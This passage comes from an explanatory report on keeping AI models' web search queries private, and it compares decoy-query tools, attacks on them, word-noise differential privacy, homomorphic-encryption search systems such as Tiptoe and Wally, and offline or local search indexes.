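If all *k* queries are equally plausible, the observer has a 1/*k* chance of guessing the real one, or one in four with three decoys.

If they are not equally plausible, the observer can use Bayes' rule. Give each query a weight *w*, which is the chance that this user would search for it divided by the chance that the software would produce it as a decoy. If the software picks its decoys independently, the probability that query *i* is the real one is

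*w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Suppose the search provider has the teacher's earlier searches, including some about prenatal vitamins and bipolar disorder. It might then consider the lithium query 30 times as likely as each decoy to be the real one (an invented figure).

| Decoys | Probability that the lithium query is real |
|---|---|
| 3, equally plausible | 25% |
| 3, each with a thirtieth of the weight | 30/33, or 91% |
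| 7, each with a thirtieth of the weight | 30/37, or 81% |
| 90, each with a thirtieth of the weight | 30/120, or 25% |
| 1, equally plausible | 50% |

One convincing decoy does more for her than seven poor ones.

Even good decoys can fail when an assistant sends several related queries. If each of the teacher's three queries has three decoys, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to pick one query from each group of four. But if the software chose each query's decoys separately, perhaps only one of the 64 combinations describes a single believable person, a pregnant teacher who takes lithium. To prevent this, the decoys would have to form believable sets of their own, such as three searches by an imaginary nurse with asthma.

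### Attacks that use past searches

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena (2010) tested TrackMeNot with the searches of 60 people from the AOL logs. They treated each person's first two months of searches as history the search engine already had. They then replayed the third month with TrackMeNot running and used standard machine-learning software to separate the real searches from the decoys.

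The software identified 48.88% of the real searches on average and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. It found every search by some users and fewer than a tenth by others. In a test on one user, sending decoys more often made no difference to the best classifier, because the real searches still resembled that user's earlier ones just as closely.

When Peddinti and Saxena trained the software on a different person's history, it found none of the real searches. The attack therefore depends on having a profile of the user. If a hosted assistant removes identifiers before it searches, the search provider may have no such profile. But if someone runs an assistant at home and pays for searches through a personal account, each query adds to the provider's profile of them.

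*SimAttack* (Petit, Cerqueus and colleagues, 2016) used a simpler method. It counts the words that a new query shares with each of the user's past queries, and gives the closest matches the most weight. Against TrackMeNot, it found 36.8% of the real searches made by 100 very active AOL users. It found 45.3% if the attacker also knew which news feeds the decoys came from, and 87.1% of the searches it labelled real were real.

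Against GooPIR, it did far better than guessing would:

| GooPIR's decoys | Found by guessing | Found by SimAttack | Correct when SimAttack gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.2% | about 88% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 50.6% | about 63% |

The last column leaves out cases in which no query resembled the user's history, where the attack gives no answer. With only a twentieth of each user's history, SimAttack still identified 19.3% of the real searches when each was hidden among seven decoys.

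Both TrackMeNot tests mixed searches from 2006 with decoys from later years, which may have made the decoys easier to spot. Petit and colleagues checked for this and found that 85.6% of the words in their decoys also appeared in the AOL searches. The GooPIR test doesn't have this problem, because its decoys used words from the AOL logs.

TrackMeNot's developers, Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum, acknowledge in *TrackMeNot* (2011) that its first versions gave no strong privacy guarantees. Houssiau and colleagues note in *Web Privacy* that an earlier review found flaws in every decoy tool it examined, and that some developers say they want to protest against mass data collection more than to provide robust protection.

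### X-Search: other people's searches as decoys

A real search by somebody else makes a more convincing decoy than words from a dictionary. Ben Mokhtar, Boutet and colleagues (2017), in *X-SEARCH*, built a relay that uses such searches. It runs in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. A search works like this:

1. The user's computer checks that the relay is running the right software and sends it the query in encrypted form.
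2. Inside the secure hardware, the relay decrypts the query and picks some past queries at random from those that other users have sent.
3. It joins them to the real query with OR, in random order, and saves the real query for use as a decoy later.
4. It sends the combined query to an ordinary search engine, which sees the relay's address.
5. It compares the title and description of each result with all the queries, and returns the results that match the real one best.

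The researchers tested X-Search by running SimAttack on the 100 most active AOL users. The attacker now had to work out both which query was real and who had sent it. With a relay and no decoys, the attack succeeded for almost 40% of queries. One decoy reduced this to 16%. With two decoys, users still received over 80% of the results a direct search would have returned. The median response time was 0.577 seconds.

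However, the researchers didn't combine queries when they tested the results. Bing's OR operator worked only with single words, so they sent each query separately and merged the results. An assistant that did the same with two decoys would have to send three searches instead of one for each real query.

### CYCLOSA: decoys through other users' computers

*CYCLOSA* (Pires, Goltzsche and colleagues, 2018) replaces the central relay with a network of users. Each user installs a browser extension, and their computer forwards other users' searches from inside its secure hardware.

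1. The extension checks whether the query concerns a subject that the user has marked as sensitive, such as health, and how closely it resembles the user's past searches.
2. It chooses the number of decoys accordingly. In the main test the maximum was seven, which every query on a sensitive subject received.
3. It picks one other user's computer at random for each query, real or false, and sends each query by a different route. The decoys are again other people's past searches.
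4. Those computers save the queries for later use, forward them to the search engine and return the results.
5. The extension shows the results for the real query and discards the rest.

Since the real query travels alone, its results are the same as for an ordinary search. Pires and colleagues compared several systems using SimAttack and 198 AOL users who had made at least one sensitive search, with up to seven decoys for each query:

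| System | What the attacker has to work out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GooPIR | Which query is real | 50% |
| TrackMeNot | Which query is real | 45% |
| Tor, without decoys | Who sent the query | 36% |
| X-Search | Both | 6% |
| CYCLOSA | Both | 4% |

CYCLOSA did slightly better than X-Search while using fewer decoys. A quarter of the queries needed none, and about a third received the maximum of seven. The median response time was 0.876 seconds with three decoys and 1.226 seconds with seven.

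Both systems use old searches as decoys, which the search engine has already received. This weakness matters more for assistants than for people typing into a search box. Pires and colleagues accept that a search engine could identify a real query because it is new, although the relay would still hide the sender. SimAttack doesn't use this clue, so the 6% and 4% may be too low for an attacker who does. A new and specific search such as "CHS-114 conference 2025" would be easy to pick out among seven old ones.

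### Adding noise to the words

A program can also replace the words of a query at random. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) adapts the differential privacy used for released logs to single words. This variant, called metric differential privacy, limits how much the replacement reveals about the original word.

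The method relies on word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. It handles each word as follows:

1. Look up the word's vector.
2. Move it in a random direction by a random distance. The average distance is the number of dimensions divided by ε, so a smaller ε means more noise.
3. Replace the word with whichever word is now nearest. This may be the original word.

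If *M* is the method, then for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any output *y*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^(ε × *d*(*x*, *x′*)) × Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

where *d* is the distance between the two inputs' vectors. Ordinary differential privacy would treat all pairs of words as equally far apart, so "lithium" would have to be almost as likely to become "skiing" as to become the name of another medicine. The metric version gives strong protection between close neighbours and weak protection between distant words.

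Take "lithium" in the teacher's query, with ε at 0.5 and some invented distances:

| What else the word might have been | Distance from "lithium" | Most that the output can shift the observer's odds |
|---|---|---|
| "lamotrigine", another medicine for bipolar disorder | 2 | e^1, or 2.7 times |
| "aspirin" | 4 | e^2, or 7.4 times |
| "skiing" | 10 | e^5, or 148 times |

The search provider would learn little about which bipolar medicine she takes, but it could become fairly sure that she takes one. *Words Blending Boxes. Obfuscating Queries in Information Retrieval using Differential Privacy* (De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro, 2024) gives the example of "treatment for skin cancer" becoming "treatment for skin melanoma". The replacement satisfies the formal definition of differential privacy but still reveals that the patient is searching for skin cancer treatment.

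The noise can also ruin the search, like other false details. "Lithium" might become "lamotrigine" or even "sodium". Other words change too, so "first trimester" could become "second trimester", and "risks" could become "benefits". Simple classifiers that Feyisetan and colleagues trained on altered text lost less than 2% of accuracy, but training uses many examples, so errors in some of them matter less. The teacher has only one question, which a single wrong word can change.

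### Why the guarantee weakens over several queries

For a text of several words, *d* is the sum of the distances between the words in each position, so the limit loosens as the text gets longer. It also loosens when an assistant sends many queries about one subject. If the assistant sends five queries that all mention lithium and adds fresh noise each time, the total distance between lithium and lamotrigine is 5 × 2 = 10, and the observer's odds can shift by a factor of up to 148 instead of 2.7. The observer would see five different replacements and look for the word closest to all of them.

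Feyisetan and colleagues designed their method for one word from each user and don't claim that it protects a user's combined data. If an assistant chose one replacement for "lithium" and used it throughout, the privacy loss wouldn't grow with each mention, but every search would be about the wrong medicine.

De Faveri and colleagues try to avoid replacements that are too similar to the original word. Their method excludes the original word and its closest neighbours, then chooses at random from the next group. It creates several altered queries, sends them all, and sorts the combined results on the user's computer by how well they match the real query. The sorting can correct the order of the results, but it can't add a page that none of the altered queries found.

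They also present a proof that the method is differentially private, but the proof assumes that every word has the same possible replacements. In their method, the possible replacements depend on the original word. If the search provider receives "sodium", it can be certain that the original word was not "sodium", and differential privacy doesn't allow an output to rule out a possible input completely. Excluding the original word may well give better protection in practice, but it doesn't provide the formal guarantee.

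### Language models on both sides

Language models can write much better decoys than a program that picks words from a dictionary. TrackMeNot had to imitate a person's typing, but an assistant's real queries already come from a language model, so the same model can write decoys in the same style. It can also invent a detailed fictional person and write a consistent set of searches for them.

The search provider can use a language model too, to look for the set of queries that best fits one person or conversation. It can also check whether later queries use something from earlier results, as real follow-ups often do. For example, a search about CCR8 led to one about CHS-114. Convincing decoys would have to follow the same pattern, so the assistant would have to read the results of its decoy searches and base later ones on them.

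No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to pit decoy queries written by a language model against an attacker using a language model on a search provider's logs. The decoy test by Jeong and colleagues comes closest. Language models both wrote the decoys and carried out the attack, but the attacker saw only the names of the sites. A search provider would have an easier task, because it can read the queries.

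*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) tested newer decoys against ordinary classifiers. The classifiers could still tell these decoys from real AOL searches with 78.31% accuracy, though they were even more accurate with TrackMeNot's decoys.

*PromptPET* (2026) describes a method that keeps an important detail in a message to an AI agent and adds plausible false ones next to it. Applied to a search, the method might produce "lithium lamotrigine sertraline first trimester risks". The teacher's medicine would be one of three, and the assistant would need only one search. But the results would probably favour pages that mention all three medicines, and the query would still reveal that she was asking about psychiatric medicines in pregnancy.

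### What decoys cost

Search providers often charge for each query. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT sent an average of 3.07 queries for each prompt that led to a search. Adding seven decoys for each query would raise that to about 25. At an assumed price of half a cent per query, the search cost per prompt would rise from 1.5 cents to 12.3 cents. The cost of running the model would also rise if the assistant had to read the decoys' results to write believable follow-ups.

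Search engines may also block the traffic. Pires and colleagues estimate that X-Search would send 10,500 queries an hour through its relay to serve 100 very active users with three decoys each, enough for a search engine to treat the relay as a bot. CYCLOSA avoids this by spreading the queries among its users' computers, none of which would send more than 94 an hour.

A large hosted assistant has less need for decoys because its other users' searches, which are real and new, already provide some cover. Decoys would help someone more if their assistant runs at home and searches from its own address.

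Decoys can also give a false impression of the user. Peddinti and Saxena mention the concern that TrackMeNot might search for HIV, drug use or bombings in its user's name. Its developers say users can prevent this by choosing different news feeds. But harmless decoys do little to hide a sensitive search, since a query about lithium stands out among searches for recipes and football scores. Decoys that hid it well would have to be about other illnesses and medicines, and a search provider might then record that the teacher had HIV or was addicted to heroin. If those records reached an insurer or a court, she might find it hard to prove that software had made the searches.

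CYCLOSA's users take a further risk, because the search engine sees the address of the computer that forwards each query. A stranger's search for how to make a bomb could therefore reach the search engine from the teacher's home connection.

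## Searching with an encrypted query

With relays or decoys, the search provider can still read the teacher's real query. Homomorphic encryption could prevent this, because it lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Her computer would encrypt "lithium first trimester risks", the search provider would look for matching pages without learning what she had asked, and only her computer could decrypt the answer.

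### Fetching a page without revealing which one

In the simplest case, the user already knows which page she wants. Private information retrieval is a protocol for fetching an entry from a database without revealing to the server which one. Suppose an index has four pages and the teacher wants page three. Her computer writes her choice as a list called a selector, (0, 0, 1, 0), where the 1 marks her page. It encrypts each number separately with fresh randomness, so the server can't distinguish the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s.

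The server multiplies each encrypted number by the page in the same position (computers store pages as numbers) and adds up the results:

Enc(0) × page 1 + Enc(0) × page 2 + Enc(1) × page 3 + Enc(0) × page 4 = Enc(page 3)

The zeros cancel the other three pages. The server treats all four pages alike and can't read the result. Her computer decrypts it to get page three.

This works with any encryption that lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by unencrypted ones. Fully homomorphic encryption also lets the server multiply two encrypted numbers, but it is much slower.

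### How the server computes on masked numbers

Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues (2023), in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, describe a search engine built on this kind of arithmetic. Its encryption comes from a branch of cryptography based on lattices, and hides the selector *v* under a mask:

*b* = *As* + *e* + Δ*v*

*A* is a public table of random numbers, *s* is the user's secret key, and *e* is a set of small random errors, called noise. Δ (delta) is a large number that keeps the 1 in the selector much larger than the noise.

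In a toy version, each page holds a single digit, *s* is 321 and Δ is 1,000. Every sum is reduced to its last four digits.

| Page | Content | Public number (*A*) | Noise (*e*) | Selector (*v*) | Number sent (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5234 | 2 | 0 | 0116 |
| 2 | 1 | 0871 | −1 | 0 | 9590 |
| 3 | 4 | 9020 | 1 | 1 | 6421 |
| 4 | 2 | 4415 | −3 | 0 | 7212 |

For page three, 9020 × 321 ends in 5420. Adding the noise of 1 and Δ gives 6421. The search then goes like this:

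1. The server multiplies each number it received by the page's content and adds the results: 3 × 116 + 1 × 9590 + 4 × 6421 + 2 × 7212 = 50,046. It keeps 0046 and sends that back.
2. The server has also done the same sum with the public numbers, which gives 1483. This doesn't depend on the query, so it can do it in advance.
3. The teacher's computer multiplies 1483 by her secret, 321, and gets a number ending in 6043. This is the combined mask.
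4. It subtracts the mask from the server's answer: 46 − 6043 = −5997, which becomes 4003 when the counter wraps round.
5. It rounds 4003 to the nearest thousand and divides by Δ. The answer is 4, the content of page three.

The leftover 3 is the combined noise. Rounding removes this noise if it is below half of Δ, so the designers have to choose numbers large enough to leave room for it.

Without the noise, an observer could recover the secret with ordinary algebra. Even with it, an observer could break the toy version by trying all 10,000 possible secrets. Tiptoe's secret is a list of about a thousand or more numbers, each up to 64 bits long, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover such a list from noisy sums. However, Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* that nobody has proved that no efficient way exists.

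After the preparation in step 2, the server can process an encrypted query almost as fast as an unencrypted one. But for Tiptoe's index, the user's computer would have to download about 0.75 GiB of prepared numbers, which is impractical. Tiptoe therefore has the user's computer send its secret to the server under a second layer of encryption. The server works out most of the mask without being able to read it, and returns it in compact form before the user types anything. Each prepared mask, called a token, works for only one search, because reusing a secret would weaken the encryption.

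### Why the server must go through the whole index

In the four-page example, the server could save time by skipping page four, but only if it could detect from the query that the teacher didn't want that page. Encryption hides the teacher's choice, so the server has to process every entry for every query.

An ordinary search engine is fast because it keeps a list of the pages that contain each word. For "lithium first trimester risks", it can look up a few lists and ignore nearly everything else. The choice of lists reveals the query even if the server never stores the words.

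Coeus, an earlier private search system, supported keyword search by having the server scan a large table of how often each word appears in each document. Searching five million Wikipedia articles took 12,900 core-seconds per query (a core-second is one processor core working for one second). Henzinger and colleagues estimate that the same method would need more than 900,000 core-seconds for 360 million web pages and cost about $4 per search. They needed a much smaller description of each page to search the web privately at a reasonable price.

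### How Tiptoe finds a page

Tiptoe uses a language model to turn each page and query into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. To compare a query with a page, Tiptoe multiplies the matching numbers in their vectors and adds up the results. A high total means the two are probably about the same thing. This needs only multiplication and addition, so a server can do it while the query stays encrypted.

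Before any searches, the server sorts the pages into groups of about 50,000 on related subjects. The user's computer downloads the language model and the average vector of each group, about 0.3 GB in all. A search then has these steps:

1. The user's computer turns the query into a vector.
2. It compares this with the groups' averages and picks the closest group.
3. It makes a much longer vector with a section for every group. It puts the query's vector in the chosen group's section, fills the rest with zeros, encrypts everything and sends it.
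4. The server multiplies every page's vector by the matching section and returns the encrypted totals.
5. The user's computer decrypts the scores and finds the best page in the group.
6. It uses private information retrieval to fetch a compressed batch of about 880 web addresses, including the best page's, and shows up to 100 of them.

The zeros in step 3 hide the chosen group. In this invented example there are three groups of two pages, and the query's vector is (3, 1):

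| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's vector, before encryption | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | |
| First page in each group | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 7 |
| Second page in each group | 4, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 6 |

The first total is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, because groups 1 and 3 add nothing. The server processes all six pages but returns only two totals, and it can't tell that they belong to group 2. This saves a lot of traffic on a large index, because traffic grows roughly with the square root of the number of pages. The server's work grows in direct proportion to the number of pages.

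Henzinger and colleagues tested Tiptoe on 360 million English web pages from a public crawl:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Servers | 45 |
| Waiting time after the user enters a query | 2.7 seconds |
| Server computation per query | 145 core-seconds |
| Traffic per query | 56.9 MiB (about 60 MB), of which 42.2 MiB comes before the query |
| Computing and network cost per query | $0.003 |

Reviewers for the conference that published Tiptoe reproduced its results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*.

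The 2.7 seconds doesn't include preparation. Before each search, the user's computer spent about 38 seconds on cryptographic work, and getting the token took another 6.5 seconds. A person who searches occasionally wouldn't notice, since the computer can do this in the background. An assistant would need a stock of tokens because it may send several queries in a row. At ChatGPT's average of 3.07 queries per prompt, a prompt that led to a search would use about 175 MiB of traffic and about two and a quarter minutes of preparation. The search itself would cost just under a cent.

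The test system could also produce only one token every two seconds, although adding machines would raise this rate. The largest search engines index tens of billions of pages. For an index of eight billion, the researchers estimate that each query would require 1,900 core-seconds and 140 MiB.

### What Tiptoe hides, and how well it searches

The company running Tiptoe's servers can see when and how many times a user searches, but learns nothing about the words of the query, the chosen group or the results. This holds even if the company doesn't follow the protocol, though it could then return wrong or misleading results.

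Encrypting the queries also prevents the mosaic effect. The search provider would know that the teacher had sent three queries one evening, but it couldn't read them and so couldn't piece them together. She could even log in and pay for the searches with her own account. That would undo the protection of Oblivious HTTP, but the encrypted queries would stay unreadable.

Tiptoe's privacy protection comes with weaker search results. The researchers tested it on MS MARCO, a standard set of real Bing queries with answers that people picked out from 3.2 million documents. They report that Tiptoe put the best document in position 7.7 on average, compared with 6.7 for a classic keyword method and 2.3 for a leading system without privacy protection.

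A search scores 1 if the best document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, or 0 if it isn't in the top 100. Tiptoe's average score is about 0.13. In about 65% of searches, it picked a group that didn't contain the best document, so the document wasn't in the results at all. The average therefore doesn't mean that users would typically find the best document in seventh or eighth place, even though 1 divided by 0.13 is 7.7. When Tiptoe picked the right group, it ranked the document about as well as a search through every group would have.

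An assistant can read far more results than a person would, so whether they include the right page matters more than their order. Searching several groups would help, but each extra group would substantially increase the computing resources needed.

Tiptoe also handles general ideas such as "knee pain" well but does badly with exact terms such as addresses, phone numbers and uncommon names. It should work well for "lithium first trimester risks", but "perinatal psychiatrist [town]" might return psychiatrists in other towns, and a search for the experimental drug CHS-114 might return pages about similar drugs. Henzinger and colleagues suggest adding a separate private lookup for each kind of exact term, such as phone numbers. That would help with terms in a standard format, but the names of new drugs don't have one.

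### Wally: searching only part of the index

*Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), written almost entirely by Apple employees, describes a way to avoid going through the whole index. The user's device encrypts the query's vector but openly tells the server which group to search, so the server does the calculation for that group only.

The choice of group could reveal that somebody is asking about medicines in pregnancy, so Wally protects it in three ways:

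- Each request travels through an anonymising relay. The device uses new encryption keys every time, so that the server can't link two requests by their keys.
- The device adds a few decoy requests for groups picked at random.
- It sends each request at a random moment within a fixed period, which lasts from ten seconds to six minutes in the researchers' tests.

At the end of the period, the server's operator knows roughly how many requests each group received, but not which were real or who sent them.

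These decoys avoid the main weakness of TrackMeNot's, because the server sees only a group number and an encrypted vector and so can't tell whether a decoy is plausible. Everyone's decoys together also protect each individual. The researchers choose the number of decoys from a probability distribution that makes the group totals differentially private, with ε at 0.1. One person's requests in a single period can therefore shift the server's odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, apart from a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

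With 256 groups and 500,000 people searching in the same period, each person needs fewer than two decoys on average. The number rises when fewer people are searching, and with 5,000 people the same protection could take about 150 decoys each.

The limit also loosens as a user searches in more periods. Under the simplest way of adding up the privacy loss, searching in three periods raises the factor to 1.35, and searching in 100 raises it to about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Asi and colleagues say that more careful accounting would slow this growth, but they leave it to future work. The protection fails if the relay and the server share their records. If one user in ten runs software that leaves out its decoys, everyone else has to send about 11% more decoys.

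The researchers compared Wally with Tiptoe and Pacmann (Zhou, 2025). In Pacmann, the user's computer streams the whole database in advance and keeps a summary of it, so the server does much less work for each query. The figures are for 3.2 million documents and a server with 10,000 cores, and search quality is the 0-to-1 score described above.

| System | Stored on the user's device | Traffic per query | Queries per second | Search quality |
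|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe (simulated) | 0.61 MB | 17.4 MB | 909 | 0.11 |
| Pacmann | 614 MB | 61.6 MB | 34,482 | 0.26 |
| Wally, searching one group | 0.04 MB | 0.56 MB | 25,974 | 0.12 |
| Wally, searching five groups | 0.04 MB | 2.6 MB | 6,667 | 0.18 |

Wally saves a lot of traffic, but its speed advantage is less certain because the researchers estimated Tiptoe's speed instead of running the full system. Their estimate is 11 core-seconds per query, while the real Tiptoe needed only 145 for an index more than 100 times as large.

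Pacmann gives the best results in this comparison, reaching about 90% of the quality of a leading unprotected method. But its stored summary can't directly handle changes to the database, which is a serious drawback for a web index.

### Compass and Panther

*Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matches the accuracy of unprotected search, but it is designed for people who keep their own encrypted documents on somebody else's server. The teacher could use it to search her medical letters in cloud storage, but not to search the web.

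Compass arranges the documents in a network, linking each one to others like it. The user's computer follows the links towards the best match, fetching encrypted pieces from the server. A technique called oblivious RAM hides the route from the server. Each time the computer reads a piece, it also fetches others, assigns the piece a new random place and writes the data back in encrypted form. This prevents the server from telling whether two searches looked at the same document.

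Each search takes several exchanges with the server (8 to 16 on average in an early version), but the delay is only about a second. The server can see when the user searches, adds or deletes something, and roughly how much data she has.

*PANTHER*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, again deals with a database that belongs to the server. Panther hides the query from the server and keeps the user from learning anything about the database beyond the results. A search company might want this second protection, since Tiptoe gives its users information about how its index is organised. However, Panther is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (Kurilenko, 2026) lists a Panther search of 10 million entries as taking 18 seconds and 284 MB of traffic.

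Kurilenko's own system encrypts the query but can still reveal what it is about. The user's computer keeps a compressed copy of the index, picks 100 likely documents and sends the server their numbers unencrypted, along with an encrypted query vector. The server scores those documents in about a quarter of a second. If most of them are about lithium in pregnancy, the server's operator can guess the question without decrypting anything. Kurilenko says that the system doesn't keep the meaning of a query private, and found that related requests could be linked almost perfectly from their lists of documents.

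### Four schemes on the same machine

Researchers usually test these systems on different data and hardware, which makes their figures hard to compare. In August 2026, Kermarrec and colleagues published a benchmark that ran four schemes, including Tiptoe, on the same server. It did not include Wally, Compass or Panther. The table shows results for 100,000 short passages. Recall is the share of the ten closest passages that a search finds.

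| Scheme | Typical time per query | Recall | What the server can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.8 ms | 0.9 | The query vector and the stored vectors |
| SAP | 2.6 ms | 0.9 | Which groups a query targets, and which stored texts are alike |
| EMVP | 10 ms | 0.9 | Which groups a query targets |
| BNTM | 44 ms | 0.9 | Which groups a query targets |
| Tiptoe | 528 ms | 0.28 | When and how often the user searches |

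The researchers conclude that their results debunk the idea that cryptographic privacy is impractical for this kind of search. EMVP's computing speed supports that conclusion, since it handled 12 queries a second on 8.8 million passages. But each answer took 126 MB of traffic, which would be a problem on a phone.

SAP appears to have no downside partly because the researchers tested it with its protective noise turned off. At the highest noise setting they tried, recall on the larger collection fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

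SAP, EMVP and BNTM also assume that the user owns the documents and encrypts them before uploading them, so they don't apply directly to a search company's web index. Unlike Tiptoe, all three reveal the groups, and in a large index a group can be as specific as medicines in pregnancy.

The benchmark may understate Tiptoe's performance. Kermarrec and colleagues project that it would take 46 seconds per query on 8.8 million passages, assuming that the whole 528 milliseconds grows in proportion to the collection. In their measurements, only about a fifth of that time is the server's calculation, which does grow proportionally. Most of the rest is work on the user's computer, which should grow more slowly. Allowing for this, the estimate is closer to 14 seconds. They also seem to have used vectors of 768 numbers, where the original Tiptoe cuts them to 192, and they turned off two features that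 improve its results. Tiptoe would still be slower than the other systems after correcting for all of this.

### What a search company would have to rebuild

Adding encrypted search to an existing search engine would take more work than adding a relay. A company would have to turn every page into a vector, build a separate index for the encrypted calculations, and get software onto users' devices to encrypt queries and decrypt results.

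Tiptoe's index is awkward to update. When pages change, the servers have to calculate new vectors, redo the cryptographic preparation and send out new group averages, a download of up to 18.7 MiB. Any tokens users have stored for the old index stop working. Assistants often search for recent information, so the company would have to update the index frequently.

Search engines can also improve their rankings by tracking which results people choose. Tiptoe's servers can't do this, because the encryption hides which results they return. They couldn't detect, for example, that people searching for perinatal psychiatrists usually skip the first result. Users could report their choices, but that would reveal some of what the encryption protects.

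Private search could still include some form of advertising. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that a user's computer could fetch relevant adverts privately, in the same way as it fetches pages, though clicking on an advert would end that privacy.

### Opening the results

Tiptoe returns web addresses but no text from the pages, so the assistant would normally have to open some of the results before it could answer. Each site's operator then sees which of the site's pages the assistant opens. The SNOOP attack infers information about a user from the links an assistant follows, so it would work just as well after an encrypted search.

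A search provider could include titles or summaries in the private lookup, but this would require sending more data. In *Lightweb*, Dauterman and Corrigan-Gibbs propose a system for reading whole pages without revealing which ones, even to the servers that host them. Loading a page would take hundreds of core-seconds of computation, but they estimate that the total cost per user could be comparable to a Netflix subscription. The system would work only for text-based pages that publishers had added to it.

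### When the assistant provider does the encrypting

In all these systems, the query starts out unencrypted on the user's side. A hosted assistant such as ChatGPT, however, writes the query on its provider's servers. Those servers would encrypt it, decrypt the results and write the answer.

| Arrangement | Can the assistant provider read the query? | Can the search provider read the query? |
|---|---|---|
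| Hosted assistant, ordinary search | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted assistant, encrypted search | Yes | No |
| Assistant on the user's computer, ordinary search | No | Yes |
| Assistant on the user's computer, encrypted search | No | No |

A hosted assistant with encrypted search would still protect the teacher from Bing, including from anything Bing might store or later leak. It wouldn't protect her from OpenAI, which has the whole conversation. Encrypting the query in an app on her phone wouldn't change this, because OpenAI's servers would have generated the query before the app received it.

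To keep her search from both companies, she would need to run the assistant on her own computer. Her home connection would then carry Tiptoe's 56.9 MiB per query, of which about 46 MiB is upload, often the slower direction.

### Where people already use encrypted lookups

No general web search engine appears to offer encrypted search as of December 2026. Tiptoe is a research prototype, and Kermarrec and colleagues say that vector search services typically have no privacy protection.

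Apple uses the technique for a narrower task. Henzinger's *Cryptography at Scale* gives Enhanced Visual Search, a feature of the iPhone's Photos app, as a working example and cites the Wally research for it. Asi and colleagues describe this kind of use, in which the phone turns a photo into a vector and looks up related information in a server's database without the server seeing the photo or its vector. The phone can then use that information to make the user's photos easier to search. Apple has also published its encryption code as a free library, so other developers can build similar lookups.

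This method suits photos much better than an assistant's web searches. The phone can look things up in the background, so a delay of several minutes doesn't matter, and each user can hide among millions of others. The teacher would be waiting for her answer, and her assistant might need the results of one search before it could write the next.

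## Search indexes under one's own control and secure hardware

An assistant can also avoid outside search companies by searching pages that its provider or user has collected in advance. Alternatively, the assistant can run in secure hardware, the protected part of a processor, as X-Search's relay does.

### OpenAI's offline web search

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT search web pages OpenAI has already indexed and saved, instead of running a live search. The setting is available to eligible organisations on plans such as Enterprise, Edu, Teachers and Healthcare. Some regulated customers may have it on by default.

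Individuals can get something similar through Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI launched for organisations in February 2026 and began offering on personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to saved pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI built it to stop prompt injection attacks from sending data out, and keeping queries away from search companies is a side effect. Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads. It doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or stop OpenAI from training on conversations, which users control separately, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

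Offline search, like Google's smaller index for businesses, would probably include pages about lithium but might miss the page of a psychiatrist in a small town. OpenAI warns that pages may be missing if they are new, get few visits, require a login or block its crawler. It doesn't promise to refresh any particular page, and ChatGPT can't always tell the user when a page was saved. The teacher might therefore get the name of a psychiatrist who stopped taking patients a year ago.

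In return, offline search can keep queries from the search provider and any intermediary. Website owners also can't see which saved pages ChatGPT opens, which should defeat attacks like SNOOP that rely on observing which links an assistant chooses. But OpenAI promises only to reduce the chance that a query reaches an outside search provider, depending on how the organisation has set up ChatGPT. Hostile instructions in a saved page can still distort the answer.

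OpenAI still sees the query and the whole conversation, as does Google when Gemini uses Google Search. An assistant provider with its own search index can keep queries from other companies, but it then has both the conversation and the searches.

### Searching a copy at home

If the teacher's assistant runs on her laptop and searches pages stored there, nobody else receives her query. How useful this is depends on how many pages she can store and keep up to date. The figures below are rough estimates that assume a web page contains 10 kB of text and takes 100 kB to download, and a medical paper contains 50 kB of text.

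| Collection | Text to store | Keeping it current | What it could tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | About 25 GB, compressed | Download a new copy every month or so | What lithium does and its main risks in pregnancy |
| 100,000 medical papers and guidelines | 5 GB | Add new ones as they come out | The risks in detail, and how doctors monitor them |
| 360 million web pages, as in the Tiptoe test | 3.6 TB | 140 pages a second for a monthly refresh | Most general questions, and some local ones |
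| 8 billion web pages | 80 TB | 13,000 pages a second for a weekly refresh | Nearly everything, including local practices |

The index takes extra space. A vector of 768 numbers, for example, adds about 3 kB per page.

Storing the pages is easier than keeping them up to date, since the text of 360 million pages fits on a single large hard disk. Refreshing that collection every month would take a continuous 110 megabits a second or so, the full capacity of many home connections. The collection of 8 billion pages would need about 100 times as much bandwidth.

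A specialist collection suits a hospital or law firm better than it suits the teacher, because most of the organisation's questions concern a known set of documents. The organisation can keep the collection on its own server, but its administrators may then be able to see the searches, as they can with Copilot's query log. If it connects the collection to a hosted assistant, the assistant's provider still sees the query and the retrieved passages.

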